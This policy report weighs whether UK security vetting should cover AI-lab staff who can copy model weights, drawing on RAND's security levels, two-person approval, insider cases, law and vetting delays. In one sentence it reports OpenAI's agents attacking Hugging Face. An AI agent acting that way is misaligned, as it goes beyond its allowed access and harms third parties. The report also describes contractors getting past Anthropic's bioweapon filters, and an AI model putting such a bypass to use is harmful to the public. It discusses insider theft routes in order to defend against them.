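The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. According to Anthropic's list of thresholds, an older edition of its safety policy required protection against weight theft once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company introduced those protections in May 2025, though this does not prove that any model had crossed the threshold. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* quotes a 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a major attack with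 "casualties potentially in the millions or more". A vetting official would give this forecast less weight than a test result.

One blogger, writing on rud.is, thinks that GLM 5.3, an open model, is as capable as Mythos 5, in which case stealing Mythos 5 would be pointless. But AISI found that two other open models were months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

### SC, DV or neither

The case for SC is that a hostile state running a Critical-rated model against British hospitals could threaten lives and seriously damage the country's security, as the loss of SECRET information could. The harm would fade as open models caught up and defenders repaired their systems, which suggests serious damage rather than the long-term economic damage the policy associates with TOP SECRET.

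Supporters of DV could reply that loss of life is also among the TOP SECRET examples, and that a custodian who stays for five years will have access to every model the lab trains in that time. DV already covers people with frequent and uncontrolled access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material, so it is not only for protecting documents. If a foreign intelligence service is the main threat, officials might want the long interview about money, relationships and travel, which is routine for DV but exceptional for SC.

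The nuclear comparison can also support the conclusion that people who control model weights would not qualify. The government listed nuclear material by name because it wanted to cover it, and it has not listed model weights.

The case for neither clearance is that officials do not appear to treat the damage ground as a reason to vet every private employee who could do enormous harm, such as an engineer who could stop a bank's payments or a programmer whose next update will reach millions of computers. When the government wanted to vet private staff in the nuclear, aviation and water industries, it made specific rules for them.

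The Cabinet Office's 2017 guide supports this narrower reading. Under the guide, the controls may apply to Crown servants, government contractors, and employees of certain other organisations that are "obliged to comply with the Government's security procedures". Their work must also involve "sensitive (not necessarily classified) government information or other valuable assets". Model weights could well be a valuable asset, but a lab that sells chatbots to the public is not obliged to follow the government's security procedures.

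For now, the strongest case is for neither SC nor DV, mainly because the lab is not bound by the government's security procedures. How much damage a theft would cause matters little here. If a lab accepted those procedures by agreement, or Parliament imposed them, its staff would fit the 2017 list and a department could apply the damage test to their posts. SC would then be the natural level for most custodians, and a department would need a particular reason to ask for DV.

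A department would also have to show that vetting was proportionate. Cabinet Office policy allows vetting where a risk assessment supports it. If a lab could remove the risk by changing a few staff permissions, officials might reasonably ask it to do that first.

### What RAND recommended about insiders in 2024

RAND's study is the most detailed public study of how a lab should guard its weights. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier labs, and describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. RAND reports that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

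Insiders are outside the scope of the second level, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system protected only to that standard. They come in at the third, which limits the number of people with each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, with a strict limit on how much data they can take out.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
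- 20 may make copies, and each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

The first group can be so large because of the limit on data. RAND suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. Some models already took up 1,000 gigabytes, so a researcher who spent the whole quota on theft would need more than 83 years to copy one. RAND warned that a thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, and advised labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full one. That would still take a lone researcher more than eight years. Fifty researchers working together could do it in two months, so the quota works well against one dishonest employee but poorly against a large conspiracy.

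At this level RAND also recommended background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. By comparison, a UK contractor with SC and no cleared site has a formal review after seven years, although aftercare continues in between.

For the fourth level, RAND recommended a programme like the one the US military uses to check the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. At the fifth, nobody would access the system alone, and protection would match what the United States requires for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments, roughly comparable to TOP SECRET codeword material in the UK. RAND thought no lab could reach that level in 2024.

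RAND's comparison with Top Secret only slightly supports the case for DV. The comparison covers protection of the whole system, including rooms and networks, and RAND added that government accreditation was unnecessary. The study was written for companies and excluded government action from its scope, so it does not address whether the state should vet their staff.

Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A department deciding how many lab employees to sponsor would face the same disagreement, and would need the lab's engineers to identify which posts could lose access without stopping research.

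### What the labs have published since

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, this limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. These measures resemble RAND's third security level, but Anthropic said they were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

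Anthropic promised even less protection against its own staff. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's 2025 safety policy, which covered "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The policy classed anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be protected against the employees this report calls weight custodians, which is probably the best argument in any lab's own documents for outside help with vetting. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the exclusion may no longer stand.

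The essay's author also argues that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's employees, not staff at Amazon or Google who have lasting access to the machines that process the weights. Other contributors disagreed with parts of the argument. Either way, a vetting scheme limited to a lab's own employees could miss people with comparable access.

OpenAI has also had to trust another company's staff. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and that everyone else used the models through an interface. RAND's third security level is stricter and would give no outside service access to the weights.

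More recently, OpenAI has tightened control over its computers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the higher standards had caused great cost and delay. These restrictions have made the people who can change them more important to the lab's security, although the pause was a response to the behaviour of models.

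Neither company appears to have published how many employees can copy its weights. A department would need that figure to plan a scheme, but the companies might well treat it as confidential.

### Which posts could do serious damage alone

The table sorts posts by what one person could do without help, because job titles are a poor guide to who needs vetting. A junior administrator could have full control of the machines that run a model, while a famous researcher may only ever see its answers. No official list covers these posts, so the clearance levels are inferences from the damage ground and assume that a department has accepted responsibility.

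| Post | What one person could do alone | Level | What could remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with full read access | Copy the weights | SC; DV in rare cases | A strict data limit, or a second person's approval |
| Manager who approves copies or releases | Send the weights to an outsider | SC; DV in rare cases | A second approver |
| Cluster administrator | Read the weights on the machines that run them | SC; DV in rare cases | Hardware that hides the weights from administrators |
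| Key-store administrator | Unlock an encrypted copy that someone else has taken | SC | Splitting control of the keys between two people |
| Log administrator | Hide a theft | SC | Logs that nobody can edit |
| Hardware technician | Remove a disk or tamper with a machine | Company checks; CTC or SC in some cases | Encryption and an escort |
| User with no access to weights | Misuse the model until the lab stops it | Company checks | None needed |

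Administrators with full control of a lab's computing cluster may be able to copy model weights from memory. Labs normally keep weights encrypted on disk, but the chips need them in readable form to run the model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which the hardware holds the key and runs only approved code, is valuable. The technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Until a lab has it working, its administrators should be treated the same as researchers who can copy the weights directly.

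UKSV already reserves enhanced SC for certain posts because they give access to specified information systems. Those are presumably government systems, but the same reasoning would apply to a lab's cluster.

People who manage keys and logs have less power. Someone who controls the key store (the system that holds the encryption keys) can unlock a stolen file but may have no way of getting one. An employee who can edit the access logs can only hide someone else's theft. Both could still contribute to a theft "indirectly", so SC seems reasonable while they have that power. Labs can cheaply remove much of it. Even at its second security level, RAND recommended logs that accept new entries but no changes, and with those in place there is little case for vetting a log administrator.

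It is harder to say which hardware staff would qualify. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of the RAND study, reports 38 ways of attacking weights in nine categories, one of which is unauthorised physical access. A stolen encrypted disk is useless to a technician, but a night alone with a running server is more dangerous because the confidential computing available on AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks. For someone who visits twice a year, an escort would be cheaper than a clearance. SC would be justified for a resident engineer who works unsupervised beside machines with readable weights.

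The last row of the table covers most of a lab's workforce, along with its customers. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that people use closed models through controlled interfaces and never receive the weights, but they can still do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. Because a lab can cut off a misused account but cannot recall stolen weights, there is good reason to rely on company checks and monitoring for users,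 even those who work with unfiltered models.

Researchers who know how a model was trained are hard to place in the table. Even without access to the weights, they might be able to tell a rival how to build something similar. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found this kind of knowledge harder to protect than weights, because it exists in documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights can stay on a few secured servers. Its measures for the two highest levels could include intensive personnel vetting. The damage ground might cover these researchers, but the rival would still need the computing power and time to train a model. Vetting everyone with valuable knowledge would also mean vetting most of the research staff. Limiting each person to the part of the work they need, which RAND treats as the central principle, seems a better first step.

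### How two-person approval reduces the number

Alder UK, the invented London subsidiary, has eight weight custodians among its 300 staff. Suppose five are researchers, two administer the computing cluster and one is the manager who approves releases. If each, acting alone, can copy the weights or send them out, all eight need vetting.

Alder might require approval from any two of the eight for each copy. That would make theft harder, but Alder would still have to vet seven of the eight, because any two people without clearance could approve a theft together.

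Requiring approval from named people works much better. If every copy of the weights needs approval from the manager or one of the two administrators, and nobody can approve their own request, a researcher can get a copy only with a cleared person's help. An administrator needs approval from the manager or the other administrator, so only those three people need vetting. At the same rate, the 1,200 or so places that Anthropic and OpenAI have planned in London would produce 12 candidates instead of 32.

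The arrangement depends on the software that enforces it. If one administrator could switch off the approval step, the other controls would give very little protection, so Alder would need both administrators to agree to any change to that software. RAND considered it critical that nobody could get round such a rule through a hidden feature or a second route to the files. For its fourth security level, it also recommended a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that a hacker who had taken over two employees' computers could not propose and approve a change overnight.

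The other weakness is the people involved. An approver who receives 30 requests a day may stop reading them, and a cleared approver could still conspire with a researcher, since vetting does not catch everyone. But a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit or deceive two people, at least one of whom the government had vetted.

This also weakens the case for DV. If a lab asked for DV because one employee could copy a Critical-rated model alone, officials should first ask why anyone had that power. The best remaining candidates would be engineers with emergency accounts, which let them bypass normal approval when the system fails. RAND's fifth level allows no alternative route to the keys, even though the data may then be lost for ever. A commercial lab with customers to serve is unlikely to go that far, so it might keep two or three people with emergency powers, and DV for them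 would be defensible.

The approvers may not work in London. If they are in California, or the weights are in a data centre outside the UK, the London office might have several researchers with access but nobody who would qualify for UK vetting.

### Data-centre staff and the terrorism ground

People can qualify for a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) without access to government information. One ground covers posts with unescorted access to "commercial establishments assessed to be at particular risk from terrorist attack". Guards, cleaners and technicians at a data centre assessed to be at such risk could therefore qualify, whether or not the building holds model weights.

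The difficulty is that someone in government would have to conclude that a particular site was at particular risk, and being expensive or important is not enough by itself. The case would be stronger for a data centre that supports hospitals or emergency services than for one that only trains models, because an attack on it would cause immediate harm to the public. Officials accept that Parliament is at such risk, and the Institute for Government notes that all parliamentary staff, whatever papers they handle, need CTC because they can move freely around the estate.

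CTC is the wrong clearance for preventing theft, though, because it has no credit check and so could miss a technician with heavy debts whom a foreign service might pay to copy a disk. At a data centre that met the terrorism test, CTC would make sense for everyone with unescorted access, and SC for the few who could reach readable weights.

Another CTC ground fits model weights fairly well. It covers posts that give access to "information or material assessed to be of value to terrorists", and does not mention classification or ownership. A model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon would surely be of value to terrorists. A department could use this ground without having to compare the damage from losing the weights with the damage from losing a SECRET document. But CTC is not meant to manage access to sensitive information, and it is designed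 to counter terrorism, whereas the labs most fear theft by state-backed actors.

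## What would government vetting add to a company's own checks?

Vetting would mainly add a search of MI5's records, which no company can see, and, at DV level, long interviews with questions that few employers could justify asking. These checks would help most against someone who joins a lab already working for a foreign state, or who hides a serious problem when applying. But most of the insiders that British researchers have studied had no plan to do harm when they were hired. A lab has to catch those people through supervision, which it can provide without a sponsor.

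### What an employer may lawfully check

| Subject | What a lab can do itself | What vetting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, right to work, employment history | Check all three | Little, since the employer has already done the work |
| Unspent convictions | Ask the applicant and request a basic criminal record certificate | Little |
| Spent convictions | Normally nothing | A search at CTC and above |
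| Personal finances | A limited credit search, if the job justifies it | A credit reference check at SC; a full review at DV |
| MI5 records | Nothing | A search at CTC and above |
| Private life | Questions relevant to the job | A long interview and interviews with referees at DV |

The law is strictest on convictions. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become spent after a set period, and an employer may not then refuse to hire or dismiss someone because of them. In England and Wales, an 18-month sentence becomes spent four years after it ends. If someone received that sentence for fraud in January 2020, a basic certificate would stop showing it in July 2025. After that, a lab that found the case in an old news report could not lawfully reject them for it.

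Employers in some occupations, including accountancy and work with children, may ask about spent convictions, but AI engineering isn't one of them. A lab can't get round the rule by making applicants request their own police records and hand them over, because the Data Protection Act 2018 makes that an offence. National security vetting has its own exemption, so officials can consider spent convictions. They would probably ignore one for shoplifting at 19, but one for fraud could matter a great deal for someone with access to valuable files.

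The limits on financial checks are less clear-cut, because no law forbids an employer from asking about debts. Data protection law requires the employer to have a good reason, tell the applicant and collect no more than it needs. An applicant's consent is a weak justification, since people who want a job can hardly say no. A lab could probably defend a credit search on someone who looks after model weights but would struggle to defend one on a receptionist.

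In a lawful search, credit agencies generally give employers public information, such as court judgments and bankruptcies, but not account balances. The lab's search would raise no concern about an engineer who owed £60,000 on credit cards but had never missed a payment. The full financial review at DV would expose the debt, and the interviewer could ask how it arose.

### What MI5 records and DV interviews add

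A lab can search court reports and sanctions lists, or pay investigators to do it, but it cannot search MI5's files. If MI5 already suspects that an applicant is in contact with a foreign intelligence service, vetting may be the only routine check that lets that suspicion affect the hiring decision. A clear result is less informative because it shows only that MI5 holds nothing of concern, which would also be true of an undetected spy.

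DV interviewers can ask about applicants' health, sex lives and political opinions because they're assessing a risk to national security. An employer that asked the same questions would be collecting data that the law specially protects, and a rejected applicant might claim discrimination. People may also be more candid with DV interviewers. An engineer might admit a gambling problem to a stranger who keeps the details confidential, but not to the manager who sets her pay.

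That confidentiality also reduces what the lab gains, because its managers could not watch for the particular weakness that the interviewer had found.

### How insiders arise

The best-known British evidence is the *Insider Data Collection Study*, which the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the NPSA's predecessor, published in 2013. The study covers about 120 cases. In 76% of them, the insider acted on their own initiative after joining, and in only 6% had the insider taken the job to do harm. Somebody else therefore recruited or exploited the insider while they were in post in at most 18% of cases. The main motive was financial gain in 47% of cases and ideology in 20%.

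If these figures held for AI labs, detecting every infiltrator when they applied would prevent about one case in 17. Vetting would do somewhat better, because it also looks for debts, dishonesty and divided loyalties that might lead someone to act later, but most of the danger would still develop after the check.

The figures may not hold for AI labs, though. The researchers could study only insiders who had been caught, and a trained spy is harder to catch than an employee fiddling invoices. Screening may also have kept some infiltrators out, which would lower their share of the cases. The sample mixed fraud with leaks and sabotage, and it predates frontier labs. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* says that the cases came from overseas as well as the UK, and that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as companies improve their other defences. A lab whose product a hostile state wants should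 expect infiltrators to make up more than 6% of its insider cases, but nobody has published a figure for labs.

The later official advice puts less weight on bad character than on what happens at work. In the NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* (2024), a set of free training modules, the path to a deliberate act usually starts with a personal vulnerability, such as having nobody to turn to for support. Pressure follows, perhaps from money trouble or a dispute with a manager, and colleagues notice changes in the person's behaviour. The employer then makes matters worse by responding badly or ignoring the signs. Many of the people in the 2013 study were disaffected with their employers, partly because managers had failed to resolve grievances.

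This account suggests that a lab has several chances to intervene, and vetting mostly covers the first. An SC check might find the debt, but it would not find the anger a researcher feels two years later when she loses credit for her work.

Predicting which employees will become insider threats is difficult because so few do. *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, a 2026 study, asked participants how they would act in invented situations. Their average willingness to carry out an insider attack was 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personality helped predict their answers, but what people say they might do can be very different from what they actually do.

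Suppose a lab tests 1,000 employees, five of whom will steal from it. A test that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the honest staff would flag 54 people, 50 of them honest. No personality test is likely to be that good. Vetting officers avoid part of this problem by looking for specific facts, such as a hidden bank account, and discussing them with the applicant.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking information or other assets from the US defence department between 1985 and 2017. Most had been active for less than two years, which suggests that a lab may have a similarly short time to notice a theft. Under a seven-year review cycle, most thefts of this kind would begin and end between reviews.

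### Four recent cases

| Insider | Vetting | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Job needed no clearance | Copied more than 1,000 files on AI chips and computing clusters, 2022–23 | Convicted by a jury in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets |
| Varun Gupta, Intel engineer | Job needed no clearance | Took thousands of files when he left for Microsoft in 2020 | Two years' probation and a fine, 2025 |
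| Hasaan Arshad, student on a GCHQ placement | DV, which GCHQ requires of its recruits | Took TOP SECRET data home on a phone, August 2022 | Pleaded guilty; seven and a half years in prison, June 2025 |
| Jack Teixeira, US Air National Guard | American Top Secret clearance | Posted classified documents in online chat groups, 2022–23 | Pleaded guilty; 15 years in prison, November 2024 |

Ding's case is the closest to what a frontier lab fears, although he took designs and software documents, not model weights. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was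 in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

To stop Ding, an SC check in 2019 would have had to find a problem three years before his first upload. If he had been a contractor in the British system with a seven-year clearance, his review would have come in 2026, two years after his arrest. Aftercare would have offered a better chance in theory, since UK Security Vetting (UKSV) expects clearance holders to report conflicts of interest, and a job offer from a Chinese competitor would surely be one. But Ding hid his plans from Google, so he would presumably have hidden them from UKSV too.

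Google had better evidence than a vetting officer would have had, because the uploads and the badge scans both passed through its own systems. A company that compared badge records with login locations could have spotted the false attendance. It could also have blocked uploads to personal accounts, or at least investigated a long series of them.

Gupta wanted an advantage in his next job, and he used Intel's documents when Microsoft was negotiating with Intel over processor prices. Vetting isn't designed to find an ambitious employee with a clean record, sound finances and no foreign contacts. A lab would do better to limit what people can download once they're planning to leave. The thief may also be a former employee. CPNI (2021) listed former staff as a separate kind of insider, and a clearance lapses when its holder leaves.

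Arshad had passed the most intrusive check in general use, but he still carried a phone into a secure area and connected it to a TOP SECRET computer. He told police he had acted out of curiosity. Police also found indecent images of children on his devices, which accounted for 18 months of his sentence. An interviewer can miss a secret that an applicant is determined to keep. But the decisive failure was that he was able to bring the phone into the room and connect it to the computer.

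Of the four cases, Teixeira's is the strongest argument against relying on clearance. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, such as his taking notes on classified reports, but didn't pass on the full details because they feared that security officials would overreact. His supervisors told him to stop looking at intelligence he didn't need, but he kept his access.

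None of this proves that vetting fails, because newspapers can report on cleared people who leak but not on recruits who would have leaked if UKSV hadn't found their debts. A fair test would compare insider acts among vetted and unvetted people with similar access, and no such comparison appears to be public.

Clearance would add little legal deterrent for people who guard commercial files. Under the National Security Act 2023, anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign power faces up to 14 years in prison, whether or not they hold a clearance.

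### What a lab could copy from IPSA without a sponsor

The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (IPSA) guide of May 2021 sets out what the government expects of companies responsible for vetted people, in a seven-part "Personnel Reliability Framework". Most of the framework concerns ordinary management, and the guide is public, so a lab that could never qualify for IPSA could still follow it.

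| Part of the framework | What a lab can do now | What depends on sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and leadership | Make one board member responsible; have HR and security share concerns | Records of clearances and classified contracts |
| Insider risk assessment | Rate the risk in each role and keep a risk register | Nothing |
| Screening before vetting | Run BPSS-type checks; list who can reach the weights | Proof that each post needs clearance; forecasts for UKSV |
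| Ongoing personnel security | Support staff in difficulty; set rules for travel, joining and leaving | Reports to UKSV; the government's list of high-risk countries |
| Monitoring of workers | Decide which behaviour to monitor; review access every year | Reviews of whether clearances are still needed |
| Investigation and discipline | Investigate incidents and fix their causes | Incident reports to UKSV |
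| Security culture | Train everyone and give them somewhere to ask questions | Briefings on the duties of clearance holders |

Role-based risk assessment should come first because it shows where the lab needs to focus. The company considers what each post makes possible, regardless of who holds it. Alder UK, the invented London subsidiary, might record in its risk register that a cluster administrator could copy weights from the servers' memory. The entry would give the likelihood and impact, the person responsible for reducing the risk, and the remedy, such as requiring a second person's approval. ISAC recommends a full review of the register at least twice a year. The register should also cover contractors, which for a lab would include technicians at a cloud company who can reach the machines that hold the weights.

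ISAC asks companies to state what behaviour they monitor, how they monitor it and what they do with the results. Its example methods are monitoring software, financial checks and training for line managers. A lab could look for unusually large downloads, logins at odd hours and repeated requests for files outside someone's project. Data protection law would require it to tell staff about routine monitoring and keep the monitoring proportionate. Secretly reading a researcher's messages because she had criticised the company would be hard to defend, and could create the resentment the NPSA warns about.

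The framework also calls for checking at least once a year that each vetted person still needs a clearance. A lab could review access to weights in the same way. A researcher who no longer needed access after changing projects would lose it by the next review at the latest, and ideally on the day she moved.

The incident-handling rules cover how staff identify, report, classify and resolve a problem, and how the company stops it from happening again. Suppose Alder's logs show that an engineer copied part of a model to an unapproved machine. Security staff would preserve the logs and suspend his access while HR found out whether he had a legitimate reason. If he had only wanted a faster computer, a warning might be enough, but Alder would still need to find out why the system let him do it. A company with vetted staff would then tell UKSV, but none of the earlier steps requires a clearance.

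An obvious weakness of adopting the framework voluntarily is that ISAC would not check compliance. A lab could skip the awkward parts, such as monitoring its most senior researchers. An outside auditor could make up for some of this, but an auditor paid by the lab has less power over it than ISAC has over a defence supplier.

### Does clearance give false assurance?

Critics of vetting worry that managers stop paying attention once someone has a clearance. A lab might let a custodian with SC approve her own requests, or ignore an odd login because "she's cleared". Vetting could then leave the weights less safe than before. Teixeira's unit shows that the worry is realistic, although his colleagues seem to have held back more because they feared the consequences of reporting him than because they trusted his clearance.

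UK vetting is officially designed to rely mainly on aftercare, the monitoring that continues after someone is cleared, rather than on the first check. This is the usual defence of vetting, but it weakens the case for sponsorship. If the lab's own managers do most of the aftercare, the lab could get most of the benefit without the clearance.

Aftercare also works less well than the official descriptions suggest. *Economic Espionage*, by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, describes a test in which researchers sent employees three increasingly blatant messages modelled on real approaches by foreign recruiters. No more than 39% of employees reported them. At that rate, a lab that depended on one custodian to report an approach would not hear about it more often than not.

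A recruiter's approach is more likely to be reported when more people know what to look for. If a recruiter contacted five engineers, and each independently had a 39% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 92%. Recruiters often try several people in the same company, so training the whole research team may help more than giving extra duties to the few with clearances.

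Sponsorship still strengthens aftercare in ways a lab can't reproduce. If MI5 learns that a custodian with SC is meeting a foreign intelligence officer, the department can review or suspend her clearance, and the lab would have to remove her from any post that required it. If she had no clearance, MI5 could still warn the lab, but the lab would have to act under ordinary employment law, perhaps without evidence it could show her. A clearance also gives officials a reason to ask staff to report a new partner or a large inheritance, which most would find intrusive if their employer demanded it.

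Vetting custodians is therefore worthwhile when a lab also has strong internal controls, but it would be dangerous to use vetting in place of those controls. A sponsor could guard against this by refusing to put anyone forward until the lab had its monitoring in place.

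## Who could be refused or delayed, and what would vetting cost?

At a frontier lab, people who recently moved to the UK would be the most likely to face delays, because officials need several years of British records to check. The fees would be trivial for a company that can afford to train frontier models, but delays would be a bigger problem. Developed Vetting (DV) would also require applicants and their partners to give up a good deal of privacy.

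### How long must an applicant have lived in the UK?

*Vetting explained*, UK Security Vetting's main guidance for applicants, sets no minimum period of UK residence. The version revised in October 2025 says only that officials may ask about time spent living overseas. Cabinet Office policy from 2018 gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the clearance level. Residence matters because the police, credit agencies and MI5 may hold no records on someone who arrived recently, so a clear result would offer little reassurance.

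AISI's *Careers* page is more specific, saying that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. Two years is below the Cabinet Office's range, perhaps because practice has relaxed since 2018. *5 common reasons for a security clearance refusal in the UK*, from the job board Security Cleared Jobs, gives three years for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV. The job board has no official standing, but the five-year figure for SC is common enough that a lab should ask its sponsor which period applies.

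Falling short of the usual UK residency period does not automatically rule anyone out. Under the Cabinet Office's policy, the decision-maker has to consider which checks are possible and whether the results are good enough. For SC, officials can also check the criminal and security records of relevant foreign countries. Someone who has spent five years in California would presumably be easier to check than someone who has spent them in a country whose police would not reply.

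Departments can also be stricter than the general policy. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) disclosed that the Royal Navy would not consider applicants from Pakistan, India and Nigeria for clearance until they had lived in the UK for five years. An engineer might therefore qualify through DSIT but not the MOD.

### When nationality matters

Nationality is a separate question from residence, and a foreign passport does not rule out SC or DV. UK Security Vetting tells applicants that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". In the civil service, these are mainly posts that demand special allegiance to the Crown, such as those in the intelligence agencies. The civil service nationality rules cover Crown employees, so they would not apply to a lab's own staff.

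A lab is more likely to encounter a nationality limit in the terms of its government work. For example, officials can mark a document for British eyes only, and the defence rules require certain directors and security controllers to be British nationals.

Nationality can still affect the assessment. UKSV may ask about an applicant's connections overseas, especially in countries the UK has difficult relations with. A Chinese researcher who had lived in London for 12 years would meet the usual residence period for DV, but an interviewer would probably spend longer on her family and contacts in China than on a Canadian colleague's in Canada.

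### An illustration: a team of twelve

The London labs do not appear to publish their staff's nationalities, so the mix in this example is invented. The example covers the 12 engineers at Alder UK, the imaginary American subsidiary, who need SC for an MOD project.

| Engineers | Time in the UK | SC, if the sponsor asks for two years | SC, if it asks for five | DV, at ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
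| 4 British | All their lives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 British | 8 months, after six years in California | No | No | No |
| 2 foreign nationals | 11 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 foreign nationals | 6 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 foreign national | 4 years | Yes | No | No |
| 2 foreign nationals | 6 months | No | No | No |
| **Total who meet the period** | | **9** | **8** | **6** |

With a two-year period, five of the seven foreign nationals qualify. The Briton who has just come home would have to wait another 16 months, and the two newest arrivals another 18, unless officials accepted American or other foreign records instead.

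Alder could start the project with nine people, which might be enough unless one of the missing three designed the part of the model that the MOD wants to adapt. Weight custodians would be easier to arrange, because with named approvers Alder needs only three cleared people, and it could probably find three who met even the ten-year period.

### Processing times since the backlog of 2022

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), UKSV's main targets were to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. It met those deadlines for only 7% of DV cases in April 2022 and only 15% of CTC and SC cases that September. The National Audit Office found that performance had partly recovered by November, to 36% for CTC and SC and 54% for DV, but DV renewals were taking 255 days on average.

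These figures are old, and the service has improved since. In Civil Service World's *Vetting better*, the head of UK Security Vetting (UKSV) wrote that processing times were back within agreed levels and that the backlogs had gone. The minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer in November 2025 that a recovery programme had reached its final milestone on 1 April 2024 and that UKSV was meeting all its targets. In April 2026 he said, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that it was still doing so.

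Outsiders can't check this. When MPs asked for the average time at each level, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025), Jarvis gave no figures. He also gave none for the share of DV cases that had met the 95-day limit. He said that UKSV regularly reviews its targets with its customers, so they may have changed since 2023.

Complaints continued in October 2025, when the MP for Barrow, where a shipyard builds nuclear submarines, told the Commons that some of her constituents had lost job offers because of vetting delays. The National Audit Office put the average intake at 164,700 CTC and SC cases a year, so nearly 25,000 a year could run late even if UK Security Vetting met its target of completing 85% on time.

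A team is more likely to be delayed than any one applicant. If each of Alder's 12 engineers had an 85% chance of finishing vetting within 25 days, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 finishing on time would be only 14%. Alder should expect one or two engineers to be late and plan the project to start without them.

The department's decision takes further time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation took an average of 12 days over ten years to assess a DV case after receiving UKSV's results, according to its *Developed vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024). A department that had never sponsored lab staff would probably be slower at first.

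Applicants cause some of the delay. UK Security Vetting's *Security Clearance Applicant eBook* reports that 80% of applications arrive with missing or incorrect data and 56% of cases include unsuitable referees or wrong contact details. Researchers who have studied and worked in several countries would have more addresses to remember and more referees in distant time zones. A lab could save weeks by having them gather this information before the sponsor opens the application.

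UKSV advises applicants not to resign from their current jobs until they have a decision. For a new recruit who needs DV and has three months' notice to serve, the wait could easily exceed six months. The lab could employ her sooner, because UKSV says no central rule prevents people from starting work while they wait. Managers have to judge whether they can limit her access in the meantime. An engineer hired for a defence project can work on the lab's commercial products until her clearance arrives, but limiting access is harder for a future weight custodian, because the commercial work is the sensitive part of her job.

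### What a clearance costs, and who pays

UKSV does not appear to publish a current price list. The last official figures come from a 2003 written answer in Hansard, in which the defence minister Adam Ingram put the average cost in 2001–02 at £34 for SC, £1,101 for DV and £672 for a DV review. These figures left out MI5's costs.

Consumer prices have nearly doubled since then, which would make SC about £65 and DV a little over £2,000. *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?*, from the job board Security Cleared Jobs, gives a similar figure of about £60 for SC, though this is a weak source. At these prices, SC for the 32 custodians estimated earlier for Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about £2,000 in total, about the same as one DV.

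The job board also reports that employers normally pay, and that independent contractors may have to cover their own costs. It is less clear who would pay for a lab's employees, because UKSV's customer would be the sponsoring department, not the lab. The department would presumably receive any bill and could recover the money from the lab.

Staff time would cost far more than the fee. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an AISI job advert reposted by IT Jobs Watch, offered senior staff a total package of £145,000. That is about £12,000 a month, or 200 times the likely price of an SC check, and a frontier lab may well pay its staff more. If a lab had to keep an engineer idle for even a week, the fee would hardly matter. The lab would also need someone to manage the clearances and run aftercare for as long as they lasted.

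### What happens after a refusal

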